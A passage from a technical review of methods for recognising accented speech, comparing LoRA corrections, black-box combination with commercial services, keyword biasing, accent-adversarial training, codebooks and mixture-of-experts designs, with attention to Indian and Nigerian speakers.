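| Personal | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The shared correction beat the personal ones in every group. It was trained on many more recordings, and much of what it learned probably concerned the collection, such as its microphones and transcription style. Katkov and Liotta conclude that a gain over the untuned model is not in itself evidence of personalisation.

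The large gains for the hardest speakers are somewhat inflated because Katkov and Liotta ranked the speakers by Whisper's errors on the same recordings they later used as the test. Some people will have ended up in the hardest tenth because of one runaway transcript, which almost any change to the model might have fixed. This affects the shared and personal corrections alike, so the comparison between them is still valid.

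The study is relevant to accents even though it has no accent labels. A developer with 15 minutes of speech from each of 50 Igbo speakers should probably train one correction on all of it before considering a separate one for each speaker.

### When nobody outside the company can change the weights

Many businesses send audio to a commercial service that returns text, but they cannot fine-tune the service or see its probabilities. They can instead combine its output with that of a small recogniser of their own. *Black-box Adaptation of ASR for Accented Speech* (Khandelwal, Jyothi and colleagues, 2020) does this for Indian English with a method called FineMerge.

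Their local recogniser was DeepSpeech2, a CTC model. They trained it on LibriSpeech and fine-tuned it on about 30 hours of Indian clips from Common Voice. FineMerge lines up the letters of the service's transcript with the frames for which the local model gives its letter probabilities. Where the local model prefers another letter but finds the service's letter plausible, the program raises the probability of the service's letter:

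$$P_t'=(1-\omega)\,P_t+\omega\,\mathbf{1}[s_t]$$

P_t contains the local model's probabilities for frame *t*, and **1**[s_t] puts all the probability on the service's letter. The weight ω increases with the service's confidence in the word. If the local model gives the service's letter almost no probability, the program ignores the service.

In one test sentence, an Indian speaker said "everyone toasted the". Google's service transcribed "toasted" as "posted", and the local model transcribed it as "to state". At the start of the word, the local model gave "t" a high probability and "p" almost none, so the combined result kept the "t". Near the end, it gave "a" only a slightly higher probability than "e", so the service's "e" was enough to change the letter. A language model then corrected the combined result to "toasted", which neither system had produced.

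| Method | With Google's standard US model | With Google's model for video |
|---|---|---|
| Service alone | 22.3% | 13.8% |
| Local model alone | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Vote between the two, word by word | 21.1% | 20.5% |
| Language model re-ranks the service's candidates | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| FineMerge | 18.5% | 13.4% |

FineMerge lowered the word error rate of Google's standard model by 3.9 points. Combining any two recognisers that make different mistakes can reduce errors, so Khandelwal and colleagues repeated the test with a local model tuned on American instead of Indian speech. The error rate was then 21.0%, so about a third of the gain came from combining two systems and the rest from tuning on Indian speech. The largest improvements were on words such as "however", "were" and "these", which contain sounds that many Indian speakers pronounce differently from Americans.

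With the better Google model the gain was only 0.4 points, and re-ranking with a language model gained as much. Switching from one Google model to the other gained 8.5 points. A business would therefore do best to try every setting and competing service first. The small model can only help where it has information that the service lacks, and today's services are much stronger than those of 2020.

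Names are the likeliest place for such knowledge. A bank knows whom its customer has paid before, and many services accept a list of words or phrases along with the audio. In a typical design, the decoder adds a bonus λ for each listed word in a candidate transcript:

$$\text{score}(Y)=\log P(Y\mid X)+\lambda\,n(Y)$$

where n(Y) counts the listed words. Suppose the recogniser gives "please send money to go chuck today" a log probability of −6 and the version with "Ogochukwu" −10. With a bonus of 5 the correct version scores −5 and wins. Services built on large language models can instead take the list as text in the prompt.

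The same bonus can make the recogniser insert a name that nobody said, if it sounds close enough to what the caller did say. The risk grows with the length of the list, so a bank should send only the customer's own payees, not its whole register. Phi-4's copying from example transcripts suggests that models which take the list as a prompt could also insert names that nobody said.

The list also has to take effect while the decoder is still choosing words. Khandelwal and colleagues gained only 0.2 points when they re-ranked the finished candidates of Google's standard model. Re-ranking can't recover a name that none of the candidates contains. A list gives the recogniser only the spelling, so it helps least when a speaker's pronunciation is far from the one a model trained mostly on American speech would associate with that spelling. Anyone who uses a list should measure the share of names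 transcribed correctly and count how often listed names appear in transcripts of calls that never mentioned them.

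## Can one recogniser serve many accents, including ones it has never heard?

One recogniser can serve many accents if its training speech includes them. Designs that handle accent explicitly help less, and less reliably, with unseen accents. When training included no Indian speech, the best of these designs cut the word error rate (WER) on Indian speakers by about six percentage points for a small recogniser and by less than two for a large one. Most of the other designs cut it by less than a point. None of the tests included a group of Nigerian speakers.

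Researchers have tried training the recogniser to ignore accent, so that "thin" produces much the same internal representation whoever says it. They have also tried the opposite, giving the recogniser information about the accent so that it can interpret the same sound differently for different speakers. For example, a word that sounds like "cot" may well be "cut" if the speaker is Nigerian, but rarely if the speaker is British.

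### Training a recogniser to ignore accent

In adversarial training, a small classifier tries to name the speaker's accent from the encoder's output. Training improves the classifier in the usual way, but it changes the encoder in the direction that makes the classifier fail:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{accent}}}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

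Here θ stands for the encoder's weights, L_text for the transcription loss and L_accent for the classifier's loss. The minus sign before λ lowers the encoder's total loss when the classifier does badly. The transcription loss keeps the encoder from discarding everything, including the words.

Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition*, tested the method on Mandarin. They had 360 hours of transcribed standard speech and 100 hours from each of six provinces. When they withheld the provincial transcripts, adversarial training lowered the average character error rate on the six accents from 17.3% to 16.6%. Ordinary training with the transcripts lowered it to 10.6%. For three of the accents, they also combined adversarial training with the transcripts, which slightly improved recognition of one accent and slightly worsened it for the other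 two.

*AIPNet* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook, describes a more elaborate version for English. It trains two networks side by side, one that must remove the accent and one that must keep it. A decoder then has to rebuild the original sound from both outputs, so the first network can't discard the rest of the speech along with the accent. This stage needs accent labels but no transcripts. The recogniser then starts from the first network. The tests covered nine accents, with 1,200 recordings each.

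| Accents with transcripts | Recogniser | Average WER | Indian | American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | ordinary | 8.7% | 11.2% | 5.7% |
| All nine | pretrained to ignore accent | 8.4% | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| All nine | pretrained, adversarial training continued | 10.1% | 12.8% | 6.2% |
| American only | ordinary | 29.9% | 41.0% | 10.6% |
| American only | pretrained to ignore accent | 27.9% | 39.0% | 9.4% |

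Indian speakers gained more than most, but transcripts helped them far more. Having transcripts for every accent cut the ordinary recogniser's error rate on Indian speech from 41.0% to 11.2%.

The gains are small partly because the encoder already learns from transcripts which differences in sound to disregard. If the training data contain "thin" with a "t" and "thin" with a hiss, both with the same transcript, the encoder learns to treat them alike. Adversarial training then adds little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it can even weaken learning, as in the third row of the table. It also removes information that could help, such as whether a speaker uses the "cot" vowel in "cut". The accent labels are also crude, so *REDAT* (2020) tries replacing them with groups found by a clustering program, or with a mixture of accents for each speaker.

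### Giving the recogniser information about accent

If λ in the formula is negative, training rewards the encoder for helping the accent classifier. This is called joint training, or multi-task learning. Another way to supply accent information is to give the recogniser an accent embedding along with the sound. The embedding is a list of numbers from a separate network trained to tell accents apart. AccentFold uses similar vectors to choose training speech, and the four accent bases of Gong and colleagues also depend on an accent embedding.

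Jain, Upreti and Jyothi (2018) combined the two methods in *Improved Accented Speech Recognition Using Accent Embeddings and Multi-task Learning* and reported relative gains of 15% on seen accents and 10% on unseen ones. But an average over unseen accents can hide large differences. Viglino, Motlicek and Cernak (2019) reported relative gains in *End-to-End Accented Speech Recognition* of 31% on unseen New Zealand English and only 2% on unseen Indian English. New Zealand English is close to Australian and British English, for which recordings are plentiful.

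*Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues, 2023) has the best comparison of the two approaches. The team trained one type of recogniser on 100 hours of Common Voice clips from Australia, Canada, England, Scotland and the United States, then tested it on those accents and nine others. The baseline had a WER of 23.7% on the unseen accents. Adversarial training gave 23.4%, joint training with an accent classifier 23.7%, and an embedding of each voice 23.6%. Training the encoder to hide the accent or to reveal it therefore made almost no difference.

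Some designs go further and use the classifier's output to choose a part of the model, which makes its mistakes matter more. In a 2020 challenge with eight accents and 20 hours of training speech for each, the winning system, described in *AISpeech-SJTU Accent Identification System for the Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), identified accents with an average accuracy of 83.6%. Its accuracy was 97.1% for Indian speakers but only 65.6% for Americans. The runner-up averaged 72.4%.

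### A codebook for each accent

Prabhu and colleagues' own design does not rely on a classifier. Each of the five training accents has a codebook, a set of 50 vectors. Every layer of the encoder compares each frame of sound with the 50 vectors and adds a weighted average of them to the frame's representation. During training, the accent label determines which codebook is used.

At test time, the accent is unknown. Recognisers commonly keep several candidate transcripts as they decode, extending each one and dropping the least likely. Here the program starts with candidates from all five codebooks and selects the codebook that produced the most likely transcript. This takes 16% more time than ordinary decoding.

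Prabhu and colleagues also forced the model to use one codebook for everybody, which shows what a wrong choice costs.

| Speakers | No codebooks | Australian codebook | English codebook | American codebook | Search over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 13.8% | 11.5% | 13.8% | 20.2% | 11.5% |
| English | 15.7% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 19.4% | 14.9% |
| American | 13.3% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 13.2% | 13.1% |
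| African (unseen) | 21.5% | 22.0% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Indian (unseen) | 29.4% | 32.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% | 29.1% |

Recognition improves by 2.3 points for an Australian speaker with the Australian codebook and worsens by 6.4 points with the American one. A classifier choosing between the two would need to be right about three times in four to break even.

For Indian speakers, always using the American codebook gave a WER one point lower than the search did. The search keeps the transcript to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is a poor guide to the correct transcript when the accent is unfamiliar. Over all nine unseen accents, the search lowered the WER from 23.7% to 22.9%. The paper's headline gain of 37% is for Scottish speakers, who contribute about ten minutes to the test. That figure matches the gain over adversarial training, while the gain over the same recogniser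 without codebooks is 28%.

The contents of the codebooks hardly matter. Untrained codebooks filled with random numbers gave an overall WER of 18.3%, against 18.2% for trained ones. The codebooks seem to work mainly as accent labels for the rest of the network.

### How a mixture of experts works

In a mixture of experts, the recogniser contains several sub-networks, or experts, and a router decides how much each one contributes. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, apply this to accents in a model called MoE-CTC. Its router averages the encoder's representation *h* over the *T* frames of a clip, since the accent normally stays the same throughout. It turns the average into a score for each expert, and then into weights *g* that add up to 1:

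$$\bar h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}h_t,\qquad g=\text{softmax}(\text{router}(\bar h)),\qquad \text{output}=\sum_{j}g_j\,E_j(h)$$

E_j is expert *j*. To save computation, the model keeps only the two experts with the highest weights and rescales those weights to add up to 1. The encoder has five experts at each of three points, one for each Common Voice accent that Prabhu and colleagues used for training.

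Without guidance, a router may send every clip to the same one or two experts. Lee and colleagues guide it in three ways. First, they add 2 to the score of the expert that matches the clip's accent label. If the five scores are otherwise equal, this raises that expert's weight from 20% to 65%, and to 88% after the model drops all but two. Second, they train the router's weights as an accent classifier. Third, each expert produces a rough transcript of its own, and the training loss includes

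$$L_{\text{local}}=\sum_{j}g_j\,L_j$$

where L_j is the loss of expert *j*'s transcript. Moving weight towards the expert with the lowest loss reduces the sum, so the router learns to favour whichever expert transcribes the clip best.

This third signal doesn't need an accent label. In a second stage of training, Lee and colleagues remove the first two signals and train for 20 more passes through the data. The router then has to choose experts by sound alone, as it will at test time. A clip from an unseen accent gets a blend of whichever experts suit it.

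The table shows results for the large version of the recogniser, which Lee and colleagues first trained on LibriSpeech.

| Large recogniser | Five seen accents | Nine unseen accents | Indian (unseen) | African (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 6.9% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Experts, no accent labels in training | 6.4% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Experts, accent labels in the first stage | 5.9% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 12.4% |
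| MoE-CTC (also a transcript from each expert) | 5.5% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The average gain on unseen accents is 4.8 points, but Indian speakers gained only 1.7 and African speakers 1.9, the two smallest gains of the nine. Malaysian and Hong Kong speakers gained about 8 points each. The smaller versions of the recogniser started from higher error rates and improved more for Indian speakers, whose error rate fell from 29.5% to 23.2% with the smallest version.

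Some of the gain comes from the extra weights the experts add, 14% for the large recogniser and 30% for the smallest. In a comparison at equal size, without the LibriSpeech stage, the WER on unseen accents fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%. With 600 hours of training speech instead of 100, it fell from 9.5% to 8.7%.

Choosing the right expert mattered little. When Lee and colleagues gave the large model the true accent labels, its WER on the seen accents fell only from 5.5% to 5.3%. In another version, the router's top choice matched the speaker's accent 72% of the time before the second stage and 66% after it. The router often sent Canadians to the American expert and Scots to the English one. The second stage lowered the large model's WER on unseen accents from 14.2% to 12.5%, though part of that drop may come from the extra training.

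### One LoRA per accent

Bagat and colleagues apply the idea to Whisper-small. They train one LoRA correction for each of the six accents in L2-ARCTIC and put these in the encoder, while the decoder gets a single correction shared by all accents. If the speaker's accent is unknown, they average the corrections:

$$W'=W+\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}a\,B_iA_i$$

Averaging the corrections produces a single set of weights, so the model runs as fast as the original Whisper and treats every speaker the same way. Each correction was trained at full strength but counts for only a sixth of the average. If the six corrections disagree, they partly cancel out, leaving mostly what the accents have in common. This may be why the mixture harms recognition of standard English less than full fine-tuning does.

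Even when the accent was known, using only the matching correction did worse than averaging all six. The best mixture gave half of the weight to the matching correction and a tenth to each of the others. Each correction was trained on less than three hours of speech from three speakers, so it had probably learned some habits of those voices that the other corrections diluted. The team also trained a router, but it brought no improvement.

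On accents left out of training, the mixture of separate LoRA corrections for each known accent barely beat a single correction trained on all of them. Its average WER was 12.55%, against 12.72% for the single correction. For Hindi speakers, the mixture had a WER of 7.19%, the single correction 7.36%, and untuned Whisper 7.64%.

### Experts followed by a language model

Mu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction*, correct Whisper-large-v3's transcripts with a small language model that has one LoRA adapter, or expert, for each accent. The language model receives the transcript together with Whisper's encoder output and writes a corrected version. They used 1,446 hours of English in nine accents, including 184 hours of Indian speech.

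Two routers set the weights of these corrections. One is a separate accent recogniser that processes the whole clip, and the other is a small router in each layer of the language model. A correction takes effect only if its weight exceeds a threshold learned in training. A second, larger language model then takes the five most likely transcripts, with a phonetic spelling of each, and produces the final text.

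| System | Nine accents | Indian | South African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3, untuned | 6.3% | 7.2% | 13.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3, fine-tuned | 3.3% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| First language model, with accent experts | 2.5% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| Second language model added | 2.1% | 2.9% | 8.6% |

Mu and colleagues report that their full system cuts errors by 67% compared with untuned Whisper, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 70% of that reduction. The full system lowers the error rate further, from 3.3% to 2.1%, which is still a sizeable gain, but it needs two language models as well as Whisper.

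When Mu and colleagues had a language model correct the fine-tuned Whisper's output without access to the sound, the WER fell only from 3.29% to 3.22%. The second language model barely lowered the WER when given one candidate transcript, but with five it lowered it from 2.49% to 2.29%, and to 2.07% when it also had the phonetic spellings. Mu and colleagues describe these spellings as pronunciation information, but a program generates them from the candidate transcripts, not the recording, so they show how the guessed words are normally pronounced, not what the speaker said.

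Errors in accent recognition do more harm in this system than in MoE-CTC. The first language model had a WER of 2.49% with an accent recogniser that was right 90.5% of the time, 2.89% at 71.3% accuracy, and 3.15% at 50.8%, slightly worse than the 3.08% without any accent recogniser. Each correction in this system was trained on only one accent and then stayed fixed, whereas the experts and router in MoE-CTC keep adjusting to one another, which probably makes a wrong choice less harmful.

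All nine accents were in the training data, so the study did not test unseen ones. The reported gains may also be too large. Many Common Voice volunteers read the same sentences, and Mu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test sentences out of training. A language model trained on a sentence could restore it from a poor transcript.

### Experts for kinds of sound

All these designs divide speech by accent, so each new accent either needs a new expert or must use the existing ones. Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, divide it by sound instead. Their method, MoPE-LoRA, has six LoRA experts, one each for vowels, stops (such as "t" and "b"), fricatives (such as "s" and "th"), affricates ("ch" and "j"), nasals, and a group with "l", "r", "w" and "y". They reason that many accents distort the same sounds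 in similar ways, so what an expert learns from one accent can help it recognise another.

The router works frame by frame. A separate model, trained on LibriSpeech to recognise speech sounds, labels each frame with one of the six classes. The program mixes this label with the router's own learned preference:

$$p=\beta\,p^{\text{label}}+(1-\beta)\,p^{\text{learned}}$$

The balance β starts at 0.62 and changes during training. When the sound model can't label a frame with confidence, all six experts get equal shares. As in MoE-CTC, the model uses only the two experts with the highest weights.

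A Hindi speaker may begin "thin" with a stop made against the teeth. The sound model learned from American audiobooks, so it may well label the first frames "t", which puts them in the stop class. If the router's own weights are 50% for fricatives and 30% for stops, the stop expert gets 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.3, or about 0.73, and the fricative expert gets 0.38 × 0.5, or 0.19. After rescaling, the stop expert supplies about four fifths of the correction and the fricative expert one fifth.

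The training transcript is "thin", so training changes both experts, mainly the stop expert, until the model transcribes this kind of stop as "th". The same speaker begins "tin" with a curled tongue, and those frames also go to the stop expert, so the router does not separate "thin" from "tin". The stop expert has to learn the difference, partly from the neighbouring vowel, because the curled tongue changes the vowel's resonances. If speakers of another accent in the training data also turn "th" into a stop, the expert can learn this without recordings of Hindi speakers.

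In the main test on an unseen accent, Dahal and colleagues left out each L2-ARCTIC accent in turn. All the methods started from a recogniser with 13 million weights.

| Method | Hindi speakers (unseen) | Average of six unseen accents |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Single LoRA | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| MoPE-LoRA | 6.0% | 10.0% |

The average gain over a single LoRA is 1.4 points (12.3% relative), and all six accents improve. That is much better than the mixture of accent-specific corrections did on the same corpus.

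It is less clear that the division into sounds caused the gain. On L2-ARCTIC, the sound model classified only 36% of all frames and 35% of fricative frames correctly, so frames from "thin" may go to an expert assigned to neither "t" nor "th". Six experts also have more weights than a single LoRA. Dahal and colleagues do not report a test with six experts without assigned sounds, or with one larger LoRA, so extra capacity could explain some of the difference.

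The unseen-accent results also look too good. MoPE-LoRA's WER was 10.4% when all six accents were in the training data and 10.0% when the target accent was missing, but removing the relevant speech should not help. The untuned recogniser's WER was 30.8% in the first test and 17.9% in the second, so the two tests must have used different recordings or different scoring. All L2-ARCTIC speakers read the same sentences. The team kept test sentences out of training in the first test but doesn't say whether it did so in the second. If it did not, every tuned model had been trained on the test text, and the model with the most added weights may have gained the most.

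### What carries over to Indian and Nigerian speakers

The next table compares the designs. The error rate before each arrow is for a simpler system from the same study, and the rate after it is for the new design. The simpler system is a single LoRA for the two LoRA designs and fine-tuned Whisper for the language-model system.

| Design | Test speech | Seen accents | Unseen accents | Indian speakers |
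|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as tested by Prabhu and colleagues | Common Voice | 14.0% → 14.0% | 23.7% → 23.4% | 29.4% → 29.5% (unseen) |
| Joint accent classifier, same test | Common Voice | 14.0% → 14.1% | 23.7% → 23.7% | 29.4% → 29.1% (unseen) |
| Accent codebooks, same test | Common Voice | 14.0% → 13.6% | 23.7% → 22.9% | 29.4% → 29.1% (unseen) |
| MoE-CTC, large | Common Voice | 6.9% → 5.5% | 17.3% → 12.5% | 18.5% → 16.8% (unseen) |
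| One LoRA per accent | L2-ARCTIC | 12.3% → 11.8% | 12.7% → 12.6% | 7.4% → 7.2% (unseen) |
| MoPE-LoRA | L2-ARCTIC | 11.3% → 10.4% | 11.4% → 10.0% | 7.3% → 6.0% (unseen) |
| AIPNet | Facebook's recordings | 8.7% → 8.4% | not tested | 11.2% → 9.9% (seen) |
| Accent experts and two language models | Nine accents | 3.3% → 2.1% | not tested | 4.8% → 2.9% (seen) |

Indian speakers appear in all of these tests, but there are few of them in the tests where their accent is unseen. The Common Voice test has 35 minutes of Indian speech, and L2-ARCTIC has four Hindi speakers. Nigerian speakers may not appear at all. The African group in the Common Voice test has 1.7 hours of speech, probably mostly southern African. The only African accent in Mu and colleagues' data is South African. It had the highest error rate of the nine accents with fine-tuned Whisper and at both stages of the new system. None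 of these studies used AfriSpeech-200, in which most speakers are Nigerian.

Adding training speech helped unseen accents far more than any of the designs did, even though it came from the same five seen accents. When Prabhu and colleagues increased the training speech from 100 to about 620 hours, their ordinary recogniser's WER on the unseen accents fell from 23.7% to 13.5%. The codebooks lowered it by another half point. Balancing the five accents within 100 hours did not help the unseen ones, whose WER was 23.9%. That result weakens the suggestion that MAML did well on unseen accents because it balanced its training accents, although the recognisers differ.

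The large general models continue the same trend. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which has no accent-specific component, had a WER of 7.8% on Indian clips from Common Voice, less than half the large MoE-CTC's 16.8% on a similar set. MoE-CTC is much smaller and was trained on much less speech, so this does not show that accent experts are useless. None of these studies added experts to a recogniser as strong as Qwen3-ASR, but the gains for Indian speakers were smaller in Lee and colleagues' larger models, which suggests that experts would help a stronger recogniser less.

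The L2-ARCTIC gains are the least certain to carry over to real use. The Hindi speakers were already the easiest group for both Whisper-small and the recogniser from Dahal and colleagues. A one-point gain there means one fewer error per hundred words, in read sentences without drug names, account numbers or Nigerian surnames. Codebooks trained on Common Voice left these Hindi speakers' WER unchanged at 30.4%, although Prabhu and colleagues write that the codebooks improved the results for every accent in the corpus.
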